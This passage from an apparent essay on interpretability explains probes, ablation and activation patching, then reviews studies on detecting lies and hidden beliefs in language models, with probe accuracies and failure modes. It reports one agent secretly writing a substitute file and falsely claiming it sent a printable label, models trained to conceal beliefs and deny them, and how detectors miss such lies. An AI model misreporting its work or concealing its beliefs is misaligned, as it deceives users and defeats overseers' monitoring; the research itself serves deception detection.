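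William James raised a harder problem in the nineteenth century. Things that harm us generally hurt, and many things that help us survive feel good. If feelings had no effects, natural selection could not have produced this match, because creatures that felt agony while eating and delight while burning would behave exactly as we do and leave just as many offspring. The match would then be an enormous coincidence.

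Robinson answers that evolution selected a brain reward system that makes animals repeat useful behaviour, and that "pleasure" means whatever feeling this system produces. Selection also made the system respond to generally useful things, so those things are pleasant. This explains why we call the feeling "pleasure", but not why it feels good. The same neural system might have produced a feeling like our agony, and the animals would still have repeated the behaviour.

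Interactionists can explain only part of the coincidence. They can say that selection favoured animals that felt pain when injured, because pain made them avoid injury. But this assumes that pain makes animals avoid things rather than seek them out. If agony had attracted animals, selection would presumably have linked it to food. An interactionist must therefore either accept the connection between agony and avoidance as a basic fact, or argue that a feeling that attracted animals would not be agony. The second option makes effects part of the definition of agony, and on that definition a feeling with no effects could not be agony.

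## Does an artificial network use what a probe can read from it?

Researchers cannot remove an experience while leaving its neural basis in place, and it is hard to silence one brain area without disturbing others. In an artificial neural network, they can set any internal number to any value and see how the output changes. This makes networks good for testing the decoder's dictum, the inference from what a classifier can decode from a system to what the system represents.

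### Layers, activations and probes

An artificial network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The numbers the units produce for a particular input are the network's activations. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use, but the activations change with every input.

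The networks in the recent studies below are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and small squares in an image. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. Each layer's attention mechanism moves information from one token's list to another's.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from these activations. To train one, a researcher runs the network on inputs whose property she knows, such as true and false sentences, and records the activations at one layer. A linear probe is the same kind of classifier that neuroscientists train on voxels. Its output depends on the weighted sum w·h, where h is the list of activations and w is the list of the probe's weights.

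A powerful probe can succeed by learning the task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains a probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the network does not encode them, and the probe can do well only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy has a selectivity of 27 points if it scores 70% on the arbitrary labels, but only 5 points if it scores 92%. In the second case, the 97% accuracy is weak evidence about what the network encodes.

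Even when researchers use control tasks, a probe may still detect something that correlates with the property instead of the property itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain how networks work, give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. They also point out that a network may still hold information from an earlier step even though no later step uses it. They recommend using probes to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervening on the network.

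### Removing units and directions

The simplest intervention is ablation. A researcher replaces a unit's activation with zero or its average value, runs the later layers, and compares the output with the original. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues did this to networks that classify images. Some units responded mainly to one class of picture, a pattern that would probably interest a physiologist who found it in a brain cell. Removing these units impaired classification no more than removing others did.

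A network can also spread a property over many units, and then no single one is worth removing. A linear probe's weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and a researcher can remove that direction with

h′ = h − [(h·w) / (w·w)] w.

If h = (5, 1) and w = (1, 1), then h·w = 6 and w·w = 2, so h′ = (5, 1) − 3 × (1, 1) = (2, −2). The weighted sum is now zero, as it would be for any other input, so this probe can no longer be used to distinguish inputs. A new probe might still read the property from another direction, so researchers train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until linear probes fail.

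Yanai Elazar and colleagues used this procedure in 2021 in a method they called amnesic probing. They removed a property from a language model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

Amnesic probing can mislead whether or not performance falls. If performance stays the same after a property is removed, the network may hold another copy of the information or have another way to reach the answer, as Barez and colleagues warn. If performance falls, the procedure may have removed other information as well, because directions for different properties can overlap. Marc Canby and colleagues assessed such methods in 2025 and therefore asked that an intervention be complete, removing all of the target property, and selective, leaving everything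 else unchanged. Methods that do better on one requirement tend to do worse on the other.

### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching replaces an activation with a value from another run of the same network, so nothing has to be erased.

1. Run the network on a "clean" input that produces the answer of interest, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" input, which is as similar as possible but produces a different answer, and save those activations too.
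3. Repeat one of the runs, but at a chosen layer replace one activation with the saved value from the other run. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Compare the new output with the two original ones.

If the researcher patches clean activations into the corrupted run, a common score is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the output of that run, for instance the network's score for one answer minus its score for another. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean output completely.

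Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary in that context. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient there. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the corrupted input switches off X, Y and Z in the earlier system, where a behaviour needs Z together with X or Y.

| Part patched | Corrupted value into the clean run | Clean value into the corrupted run |
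|---|---|---|
| X | Behaviour continues | No behaviour |
| Z | Behaviour stops | No behaviour |
| X and Y | Behaviour stops | No behaviour |
| X and Z | Behaviour stops | Behaviour returns |

X by itself seems irrelevant in both directions. But if the corrupted input had switched off only X and Y, restoring X would have been enough. A patching result therefore depends on the pair of inputs as well as on the part being patched.

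### A network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probes in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and makes a token for each. They made 1,000 images of one to ten black shapes and trained the network on three-quarters of them until it counted without mistakes. The network has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. Its answer comes from an extra token, CLS, which belongs to no patch and collects information from the other tokens.

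In the basic experiment, the clean image contained shapes A and B and the corrupted image contained only A, so the correct answers were 2 and 1. Huang and Chang patched one token at a time, at each layer and in both directions.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read the count from a shape's token? | Barely | Partly | Yes, over 90% accurate |
| Does patching that token change the answer? | Yes, for shape B | Yes, even for shape A | No |
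| Can a probe read the count from CLS? | Barely | Yes, over 90% accurate | Yes |
| Does patching CLS change the answer? | No | No | Yes |

The early result for B is expected, since patching in B's token amounts to adding a shape. The result for A is more surprising because A appears in both images. When the researchers patched A's token from the middle layers of the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the answer changed from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. A's token must have carried information about the rest of the image by the middle layers.

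When Huang and Chang took a rectangle's token from an image with three shapes and put it into an image with the rectangle alone, the network's answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3, so the token did not carry an exact count. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

In the final layers, the shapes' tokens carry the count but have no effect on the answer. This is partly because the network takes its answer from CLS after the last layer, so by then nothing in the other tokens can matter, however accurately a probe reads them. To establish the same thing about a group of neurons, an anatomist would have to trace every fibre that leaves them. In the middle layers, by contrast, the contents of CLS can still reach the output. Huang and Chang suggest that patching CLS there fails because the shapes' tokens are still writing to it.

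The claim that the middle-layer tokens carry little readable information is less secure. Each probe read 768 numbers per token but had only about 750 training images. A linear probe with so few examples for that many inputs can fail on new images even when the information is there. The patching results do not have this weakness, though they come from one small network and very simple pictures.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter?

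A probe for a complicated property may read a mixture of things, only some of which affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated such a mixture in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They gave it factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction in the activations at layer 20, calculated by a method from Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024). A randomly chosen true statement scored higher on the probe than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

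To take the direction apart, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list, in this case of 16,384:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active the feature is. The probe's reading is then approximately the sum of the terms fᵢ(w·dᵢ). Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely each one lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in fᵢ would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one.

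They then removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation. Removing features high in both rankings flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number of features high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The next table compares sets of 16 features with the whole direction.

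| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features chosen for both alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The whole direction affects the answers, so this probe was reading a signal the network uses. But the study undermines the practice of using a probe's weights to identify which features produce this effect. A feature can line up closely with the probe and still contribute almost nothing if it is rarely active, because then fᵢ is close to zero. When the researchers took activity into account, 16 features had nearly as much effect as the whole direction.

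The contrast between shared and probe-only features was also weaker in a stricter test, in which the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features.

Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In a test with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The imbalance arose partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which left few "False" answers to change. But the reported accuracies imply that at least 70 of those 86 statements were true, even though fewer than half of the model's original "True" answers were correct. The features therefore seem to carry some information about truth that the model uses when it answers "True", but this is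 far from showing that they control deception.

Removing more features did not always have a larger effect. Flips peaked at 31% when Tiwari and colleagues removed 96 shared features and fell to 10% when they removed all 126, because the last ones pushed the answer the other way. Similarly, in the small Space Invaders network, a second removal undid the harm from the first. Tiwari and colleagues tested only one model, one layer and one main task, so nobody yet knows how typical their percentages are.

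### Emotion that does not reach the answer

Some models answer much less accurately than a probe of their own activations. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five speech models whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. The models averaged 47% correct across two collections of recordings. A linear probe that read their activations at the moment of answering averaged 75%. Guessing would average 25%.

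On average, the models lost about 10 of the 28 percentage points by making poor use of the scores they gave the four answers. They favoured certain answers regardless of the audio. Correcting for this raised accuracy in every test, by between 1 and 14 points, but never recovered all of that loss. The other 18 points or so depended on information that a probe could read from the activations but not from the four scores.

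To test whether that extra information affected the answers, the researchers took pairs of recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions. They patched activations from one recording into the other, along four directions at a time. Patching directions that feed the answer scores changed between 2% and 36% more answers than patching random directions. Patching directions from which a probe could read emotion, but which do not feed those scores, changed at most 2% more answers than patching random directions.

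Emotion could be spread over many more than four directions. The result also depends on the layer. At a middle layer of one model, patching the outside directions moved answers towards the other recording's emotion as much as patching the answer directions did. The effect was weaker at later layers.

The results of a companion study appear at first to conflict with this. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested four speech models, three of them from the earlier study. They calculated the difference between a model's average activations for two contrasting kinds of speech, such as angry and neutral, and added a multiple of it at a late layer. The scores moved in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. In one case, the share of angry recordings that the model classed as angry rose from 37% to 100%, but the model also began to class some neutral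 recordings as angry.

The results are compatible because the companion study did not exclude the directions that feed the answer, so the signal it added may have acted through the directions the model normally uses. Adding a strong signal also shows only that the model can respond to it, not that the model relies on it when processing ordinary speech.

### How interventions mislead

A language model can compensate for a missing part within a single run. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the small language model GPT-2 picks out a name in a sentence. When they disabled the attention heads that normally did this, other heads took over. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that removing one attention layer from a language model often caused a later layer to compensate, and called this the Hydra effect.

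This can happen without the network adapting, because its fixed weights already make the later layer's output depend on the earlier layer's. Suppose that one head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and that a later head adds 2 only if the score is still low. Removing the first head lowers the score only from 3 to 2, although that head had contributed 3. A researcher can uncover this by repeating the run with the later head held at its original output of 0, which makes the score fall by the full 3. Physiologists cannot hold activity in the rest of a brain fixed in this way.

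An intervention can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. If a unit's activation always lies between 8 and 10, setting it to zero removes information but also gives later layers a value they never received in training. They may fail for that reason alone, as the finches' song did when experimenters suddenly silenced Nif. Replacing an activation with its average can cause the same problem. A unit that is −1 or +1 about equally often has an average near 0, a value it never takes.

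Patching uses values from real runs, which reduces this risk, but the combination of values may still be one that no real input produces. For example, no single image produces shape A's token from a two-shape picture alongside activity from a one-shape picture in the rest of the network. Checking that the output is still sensible, as Tiwari and colleagues did, detects severe damage, but a network can give a well-formed answer from a very unusual internal state.

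Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a further weakness of patching along a single direction. Suppose an activation has two parts, (u, v), and is (1, 0) on inputs of type A and (−1, 0) on inputs of type B. The input type can be read from u, but the later layers ignore u and respond only to v, which is zero on every real input.

Now a researcher patches the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a type A run into a type B run. This moves the activation by the difference between the two runs along that direction, which is (1, 1), and gives

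(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The dormant part is now active and the output changes. The researcher might conclude that the network encodes the difference between A and B along this direction, though the network normally makes no use of this activation. In this example, patching the whole activation would expose the mistake, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. A result is therefore suspect when patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

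### Several explanations can fit

Even when every intervention works as intended, it may support more than one explanation. Researchers often explain a behaviour by picking out a circuit, a set of parts that work together to produce it. Barez and colleagues propose scores for how necessary and how sufficient a circuit S is:

necessity = 1 − (performance without S) / (normal performance),

sufficiency = (performance with only S) / (normal performance).

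In the X, Y, Z system, the circuit made of X and Z scores 1 on both, because it produces the behaviour by itself and removing it leaves only Y, which cannot produce it. The circuit made of Y and Z also scores 1 on both, so two researchers could each publish a perfect result and disagree about which parts are responsible. Real circuits rarely score this high. According to Barez and colleagues, they typically account for 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and redundant pathways are one reason a circuit is seldom both fully necessary and fully sufficient.

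The choice of variables raises a similar problem. A pair of activations x and y can equally well be described by their sum and their difference, since either pair of numbers gives the other. Removing x and removing the sum are nevertheless different experiments, and nothing in the network marks one description as the right one. (Shapley values also change when the experimenter divides a system differently.)

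Which features a truth probe relies on can depend on how it is trained. Tiwari and colleagues also trained ordinary logistic-regression probes on their truth data, with different penalties on large weights. Every version classified at least 98% of its training data correctly. But of the 30 features that mattered most to the version without a penalty, only about 23 were also in the top 30 with a light penalty, and about 4 with a heavy one. The researchers left these probes out of their main analysis for this reason.

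A null result may mean only that the researcher tested the wrong direction in the network's activations. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models trained on both pictures and text use visual information to solve puzzles that contain only words. For each model, they calculated the direction between its average activations for text and for images, and removed it.

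In Chameleon-7B, removing this direction at one layer lowered accuracy on written navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points and slightly raised it on logic puzzles. The direction accounted for only 0.14% of the activations' strength after the researchers subtracted the average, so someone looking for large signals would have missed it. In another model, BAGEL, a probe could read spatial information from one such direction with 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did no particular harm to the model's performance on spatial puzzles.

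The larger Chameleon-30B at first seemed not to use such a direction. Zhang and colleagues had estimated it without showing the model real images, and removing it had no clear effect at any of the 19 settings they tried. When they estimated it again from real images that the model had processed normally, they got a different direction. Removing the new direction hurt navigation 33 points more than logic. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the larger model does not use visual information in these puzzles.

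Some methods match a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Denis Sutter and colleagues showing that, if the matching rule can be arbitrarily complicated, it can match an algorithm to almost any network, even an untrained one with random weights. A match is informative only if the rule is simple, so researchers have to assume something about how networks encode information before they can test what the information is.

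### How much does better access help?

| | Brains | Artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A small sample of neurons, or averages over very many | Every activation |
| Repeating a trial | The brain is never in quite the same state twice | The same run, as often as needed |
| Setting one variable | Drugs, light and currents also affect other cells | Exact, at any value |
| Holding later stages fixed | Not possible in practice | Possible with saved activations |
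| Compensation | Over a fraction of a second to weeks | Within a single run |

An unrecorded common cause is one of the worst obstacles in neuroscience. Researchers can avoid it in an artificial network because they can record everything that causes an activation: the input, the weights and the earlier activations. A common cause can stay hidden only if they leave some of these out of their analysis. They can also repeat a run exactly, so any difference that appears when they add a patch must come from the patch.

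Even with complete access to a network, there are too many possible experiments to run them all. Testing every pair of features in the autoencoder for Gemma would take more than 134 million experiments, and pairs would not be enough, because some redundancies involve more than two parts. Researchers would also still have to work out which variables to use, as the microprocessor experiment showed.

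Researchers could more often train the same network again from a different random start to see whether a finding recurs, which physiologists cannot do with an animal. Huang and Chang ran all their experiments on one trained copy of their counting network. Tiwari and colleagues repeated theirs with five samples of data, but always on the same trained Gemma. Both studies were very thorough, but their findings might not recur in networks trained from a different start.

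## Can activations show what a language model believes or intends?

When Tiwari and colleagues removed a truth probe's direction from Gemma's activations, some of the model's answers changed, so the model was using something the probe could read. Researchers often go further and say that such a direction represents what the model believes. If so, an auditor could compare a model's statements with its beliefs. But saying that a model believes something can mean that its activations carry information about what is true, that this information influences what the model does, or that the model has a mental state like a person's belief. Researchers can use probes and interventions to test the first two, but whether the model has a belief also depends on what a belief is.

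### From a truth direction to a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false and helps to determine what the model writes. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy. What researchers read from the state is mostly correct on subjects where the model should know the answers, such as the capital of France.
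- Coherence. The readings respect logic. If "Paris is in France" gets a high probability, "Paris is not in France" gets a low one, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning makes no difference.
- Uniformity. The same method of reading works for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
- Use. The model relies on the state, in the way that a thinker relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

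A probe's accuracy alone does not show that it detects truth, because many other properties correlate with truth in any practical set of test sentences. A well-settled truth is usually also something that most Westerners believe and that anyone can check online. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that detected true statements with high accuracy, but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

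Collin Burns and colleagues had meanwhile tried to find beliefs without telling the probe which sentences were true. Their 2022 method takes a claim A and its negation, and looks for a probe that makes the following sum as small as possible:

[p(A) − (1 − p(not A))]² + [the smaller of p(A) and p(not A)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for giving 0.5 to everything. A perfect truth probe would give 1 to the true sentence in each pair and 0 to the false one, so both terms would be zero. But both would also be zero for a probe that detected what most Westerners believe, as long as most of them had a view on each claim. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that too many things other than belief are coherent in this sense, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued much the same in 2023. The probes that Burns and colleagues trained also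 became unreliable when sentences were reworded with negations. This early dispute led researchers to look for directions that still work when sentences are negated or combined.

There is some evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negated. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement, since nobody could read a model's beliefs on a new subject if each subject had its own code. A model without uniformity might still keep track of the truth in a piecemeal way that is inconvenient for researchers, so failing this requirement is a weaker reason to deny that a model has beliefs than failing the condition of use.

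To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If it recommends the umbrella, but switches to the newspaper after a researcher pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the state is affecting its advice in the way a belief should. Most actual tests check only whether an intervention changes the model's answer when it is asked if a statement is true. A state that merely controlled the choice between the words "True" and "False" could pass them. The effect a belief should have is also hard to specify in advance, because it depends on the model's aims. A model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them would both benefit from accurate beliefs, but they would write different things.

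Some critics think that evidence from activations could never establish belief, because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that training rewards predicting words, and that tracking the truth may be one way to do this well. Similarly, natural selection favored people who left more offspring, and people came to hold many true beliefs as a result. This argument shows that a language model could have beliefs, but it doesn't show that any model does.

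### How can anyone tell that a model is lying?

Lies are a good test of whether a probe detects beliefs, because a liar's statements differ from the liar's beliefs. But researchers commonly define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, so to label an answer as a lie they need to know what the model believes, which is what they wanted to learn from the probe.

The simplest way to collect examples of a model lying is to instruct it to lie. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and labelled each answer according to the instruction. But in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer. Kumar measured the probes by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing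 gives 0.5. In one model, the AUROC was 0.998 for the deceptive examples with false answers and 0.999 for those with correct answers. The probe was therefore not detecting false answers. It might have been detecting an intention to deceive that the model sometimes failed to carry out, but the simpler explanation is that it detected the instruction.

Researchers can instead find out what a model answers when nothing pushes it to lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) takes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question as its true belief, then repeats the question with a user who prefers a different answer. If the model now agrees with the user, the example counts as deceptive. But the model's belief might change when it is given the user's opinion, in which case the new answer would not be deceptive.

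Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give reasons to think that a model that says something false may be mistaken or playing a role rather than lying. They told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini abandon the claim. They think the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about its own identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. With other prompts, the model seems to be acting. A common honesty test casts the model as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. Across prompts of this kind, it nearly always gave its real identity once someone told it to stop playing the role.

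A false answer may also be an attempt to follow awkward instructions. In an early version of another test, the prompt contained a question about modifying viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help to build a weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it did so to disrupt the user's plan. The explanation makes it unlikely that the wrong letter was meant to mislead the user.

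Smith and colleagues are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a system acts because of the effect it expects to have on someone's beliefs. They compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it whined the same way to an obviously sceptical owner, that would suggest a habit rather than a plan. Experimenters can similarly test a language model by changing what its audience appears to know, but they still have to assume that the model accepts the new situation as real.

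Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, looked for better evidence of belief in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They trained models to hide a fact or a habit, and checked that the models stated it in this reasoning. One model had learned to assume that the user was a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that it should use the feminine form and wrote "je suis allée". Asked whether it knew the user's gender, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it did, but denied it in its answer. The translation shows that the assumption affected something other than the denial. Most earlier models trained to lie had not passed comparable checks, so they may have sincerely adopted the false claim or only learned to repeat it.

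Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this solution. Showing that a model holds the hidden belief is itself a way of detecting its lies, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they can already detect. A detector that works on these cases might fail on a model whose reasoning contains no sign that it is lying.

Another approach defines deception without referring to beliefs. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday tasks in simulated applications and compared their reports with a record of what had happened. In one task, a model had to forward a return label, but the file was unreadable. One model told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own text file under the original file's name and reported that it had sent the printable label. Zhang and colleagues count this as deceptive because the report misleads the user about things the model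 had already observed, whatever the model intended. Their probes, however, read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts. A successful probe would show that GLM's activations distinguish misleading reports from honest ones, but not what the model that wrote the reports believed at the time.

### Do probes recognise new kinds of lie?

The most encouraging evidence comes from tests across languages and models. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. It also reports that probes transfer between model families, and between lies told in a role and lies told in a bluffing game. A probe that works in Russian and Chinese can't depend on particular English words. But in both the role and the game, the model is asked to mislead someone, so the probe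 may be detecting that request, as Kumar's probes apparently did.

Kumar found much worse results when the kind of deception changed. In the largest model, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 1.00 on new examples of the same kind, 0.46 on deception while playing a role, and 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's estimated belief. In the last case, the probe usually ranked honest statements as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.853, but someone monitoring an unfamiliar model would not know to reverse them.

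Changes of style were easier to deal with. Probes trained on plain text fell to chance when the largest model wrote like a pirate or a poet. After Kumar added four styles to the training examples, the average AUROC on four other styles was 0.983. More varied training can therefore stop a probe from relying on tone, but these experiments don't show that it can make one probe work for every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It recommends choosing a probe for the type of deception expected. That is sensible for an organisation that knows what it is looking for, but it means giving up on a single measure of whether a model is lying.

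Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on lies that models had learned through training. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors based on activations or on the probabilities of the model's answers typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on lies learned through training. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the learned lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Activation probes may also have done badly because the new models differed in several ways from the models used to train the probes.

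The best-controlled test, in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), used lies and honest answers with exactly the same words. The paper worked with a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A denial counts as a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer. For one Llama model, 125 of the 139 lies were denials. A rule that flagged every denial, without using activations, would have an AUROC of 0.916. A probe could therefore seem excellent at detecting these lies while detecting only the words "I do not know".

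The researchers had the models play deceptive and honest characters, and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. On three of the benchmark's four models, the resulting direction generalized to other kinds of lie better than probes trained on a single dataset. But when the researchers compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers, all worded "I do not know the answer.", such directions did no better on Llama than randomly chosen directions could, because they had mostly been picking up differences in wording.

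Al Zami and colleagues then built a second direction, based on whether the model knew the answer to a question. They put the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The result is good evidence that some models' activations carry information about whether they know an answer, even while they deny knowing it. It is weaker evidence of an intention to deceive, because the researchers wrote the denials. The two sets of questions also differed in subject and form, although a replication with more closely matched questions met all 11 criteria the researchers had set beforehand.

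Even a detector that ranks lies well can raise too many false alarms. Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of honest answers would trigger an alarm, and none of six detectors then caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is a lie. In 100,000 answers, the best detector would flag 47 of the 100 lies and 999 honest answers, so more than 95% of its alarms would be false. Reverse inference from brain scans has the same base-rate problem. A detector of this quality could still help an auditor decide which conversations to read, but Cooney and colleagues think current methods are far from good enough to support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal".

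### A decision or the next word?

Claims about intentions raise a similar problem. Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that leads up to the answer. Even if a probe can read the final answer from the activations partway through, the model may not have settled on that answer, and the rest of the reasoning may still affect it. The passage may mention several possible answers, and just before a model writes a name, its activations must carry what it needs to produce that name, so the probe may be detecting only the upcoming word.

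Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated these possibilities in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave models invented puzzles with several candidate answers and included only puzzles that the model eventually solved. They looked at the activations immediately before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet mentioned the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to mention and another to predict its final answer.

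| Model | Next candidate mentioned | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (chance 23.4%) | 22.1% (chance 18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (chance 24.4%) | 24.0% (chance 19.2%) |

The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. An experimenter who tested only the last position might have concluded that the probe had found the model's decision.

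The result does not hold everywhere. When Han and colleagues tested another model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary multiple-choice questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned. The probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by 23 for the next option. It could often read the final answer before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12% of the time, so it was predicting the model's eventual choice rather than the correct answer.

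This looks more like an early decision, but it could also be an early leaning that might still change. The two experiments used different tasks, models, probes and positions, so we can't tell why their results differ. Han and colleagues tried a matched comparison, but some probes failed to train properly, and they rightly did not treat this as evidence that the information was missing.

They had also planned to test whether the probe's direction had a causal effect by pushing activations along it. Before interpreting the results, they checked whether pushing activations towards a different candidate just before the answer could change the answer. It did not in any of 400 cases. Because the method failed this check, the experiment supported no conclusion about whether the probe's direction matters.

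In an exploratory test, the researchers took the activation at one layer just before a mention of one candidate and replaced all of it with the activation from just before a mention of another. The model then mentioned the second candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the same text. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The activation therefore strongly influenced which name came next, as expected, since the model uses it to produce the next word. The small difference in final answers suggests that the swap seldom affected them. But the test covered only 397 cases, and the researchers had not decided beforehand how small a difference would count as no effect.

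### Predicting a story and changing it

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models, like human storytellers, can plan events long before writing them. Four models each wrote 500 stories in response to the prompt "Write a long story". Another model divided the stories into 23,355 important events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world, or as more than one of these. The researchers then trained probes on the activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of later ones.

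In all four models, the probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type was. This does not necessarily mean the models had planned those events, since a reader who has just finished a scene in which one brother cheats another can also predict trouble between them. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on numerical summaries of the meaning of the text so far. The activations gave significantly better predictions than both main text summaries for the next event, but not for later ones. For later events, the probes may have relied on what the story had already established. A better text summary might also predict the next event as well as the activations do.

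The researchers then tried to change the stories by adding the direction that predicted social events (events that change a relationship) to the activations at every step of writing. In the model OLMo, a fairly strong push raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and an opposite push lowered it by 24. Doubling the strength increased both effects, but 7 of the 100 stories pushed toward social events then contained no events at all. In Gemma, where social events were about as easy to predict, pushing in either direction reduced their share at higher strengths and often ruined the writing.

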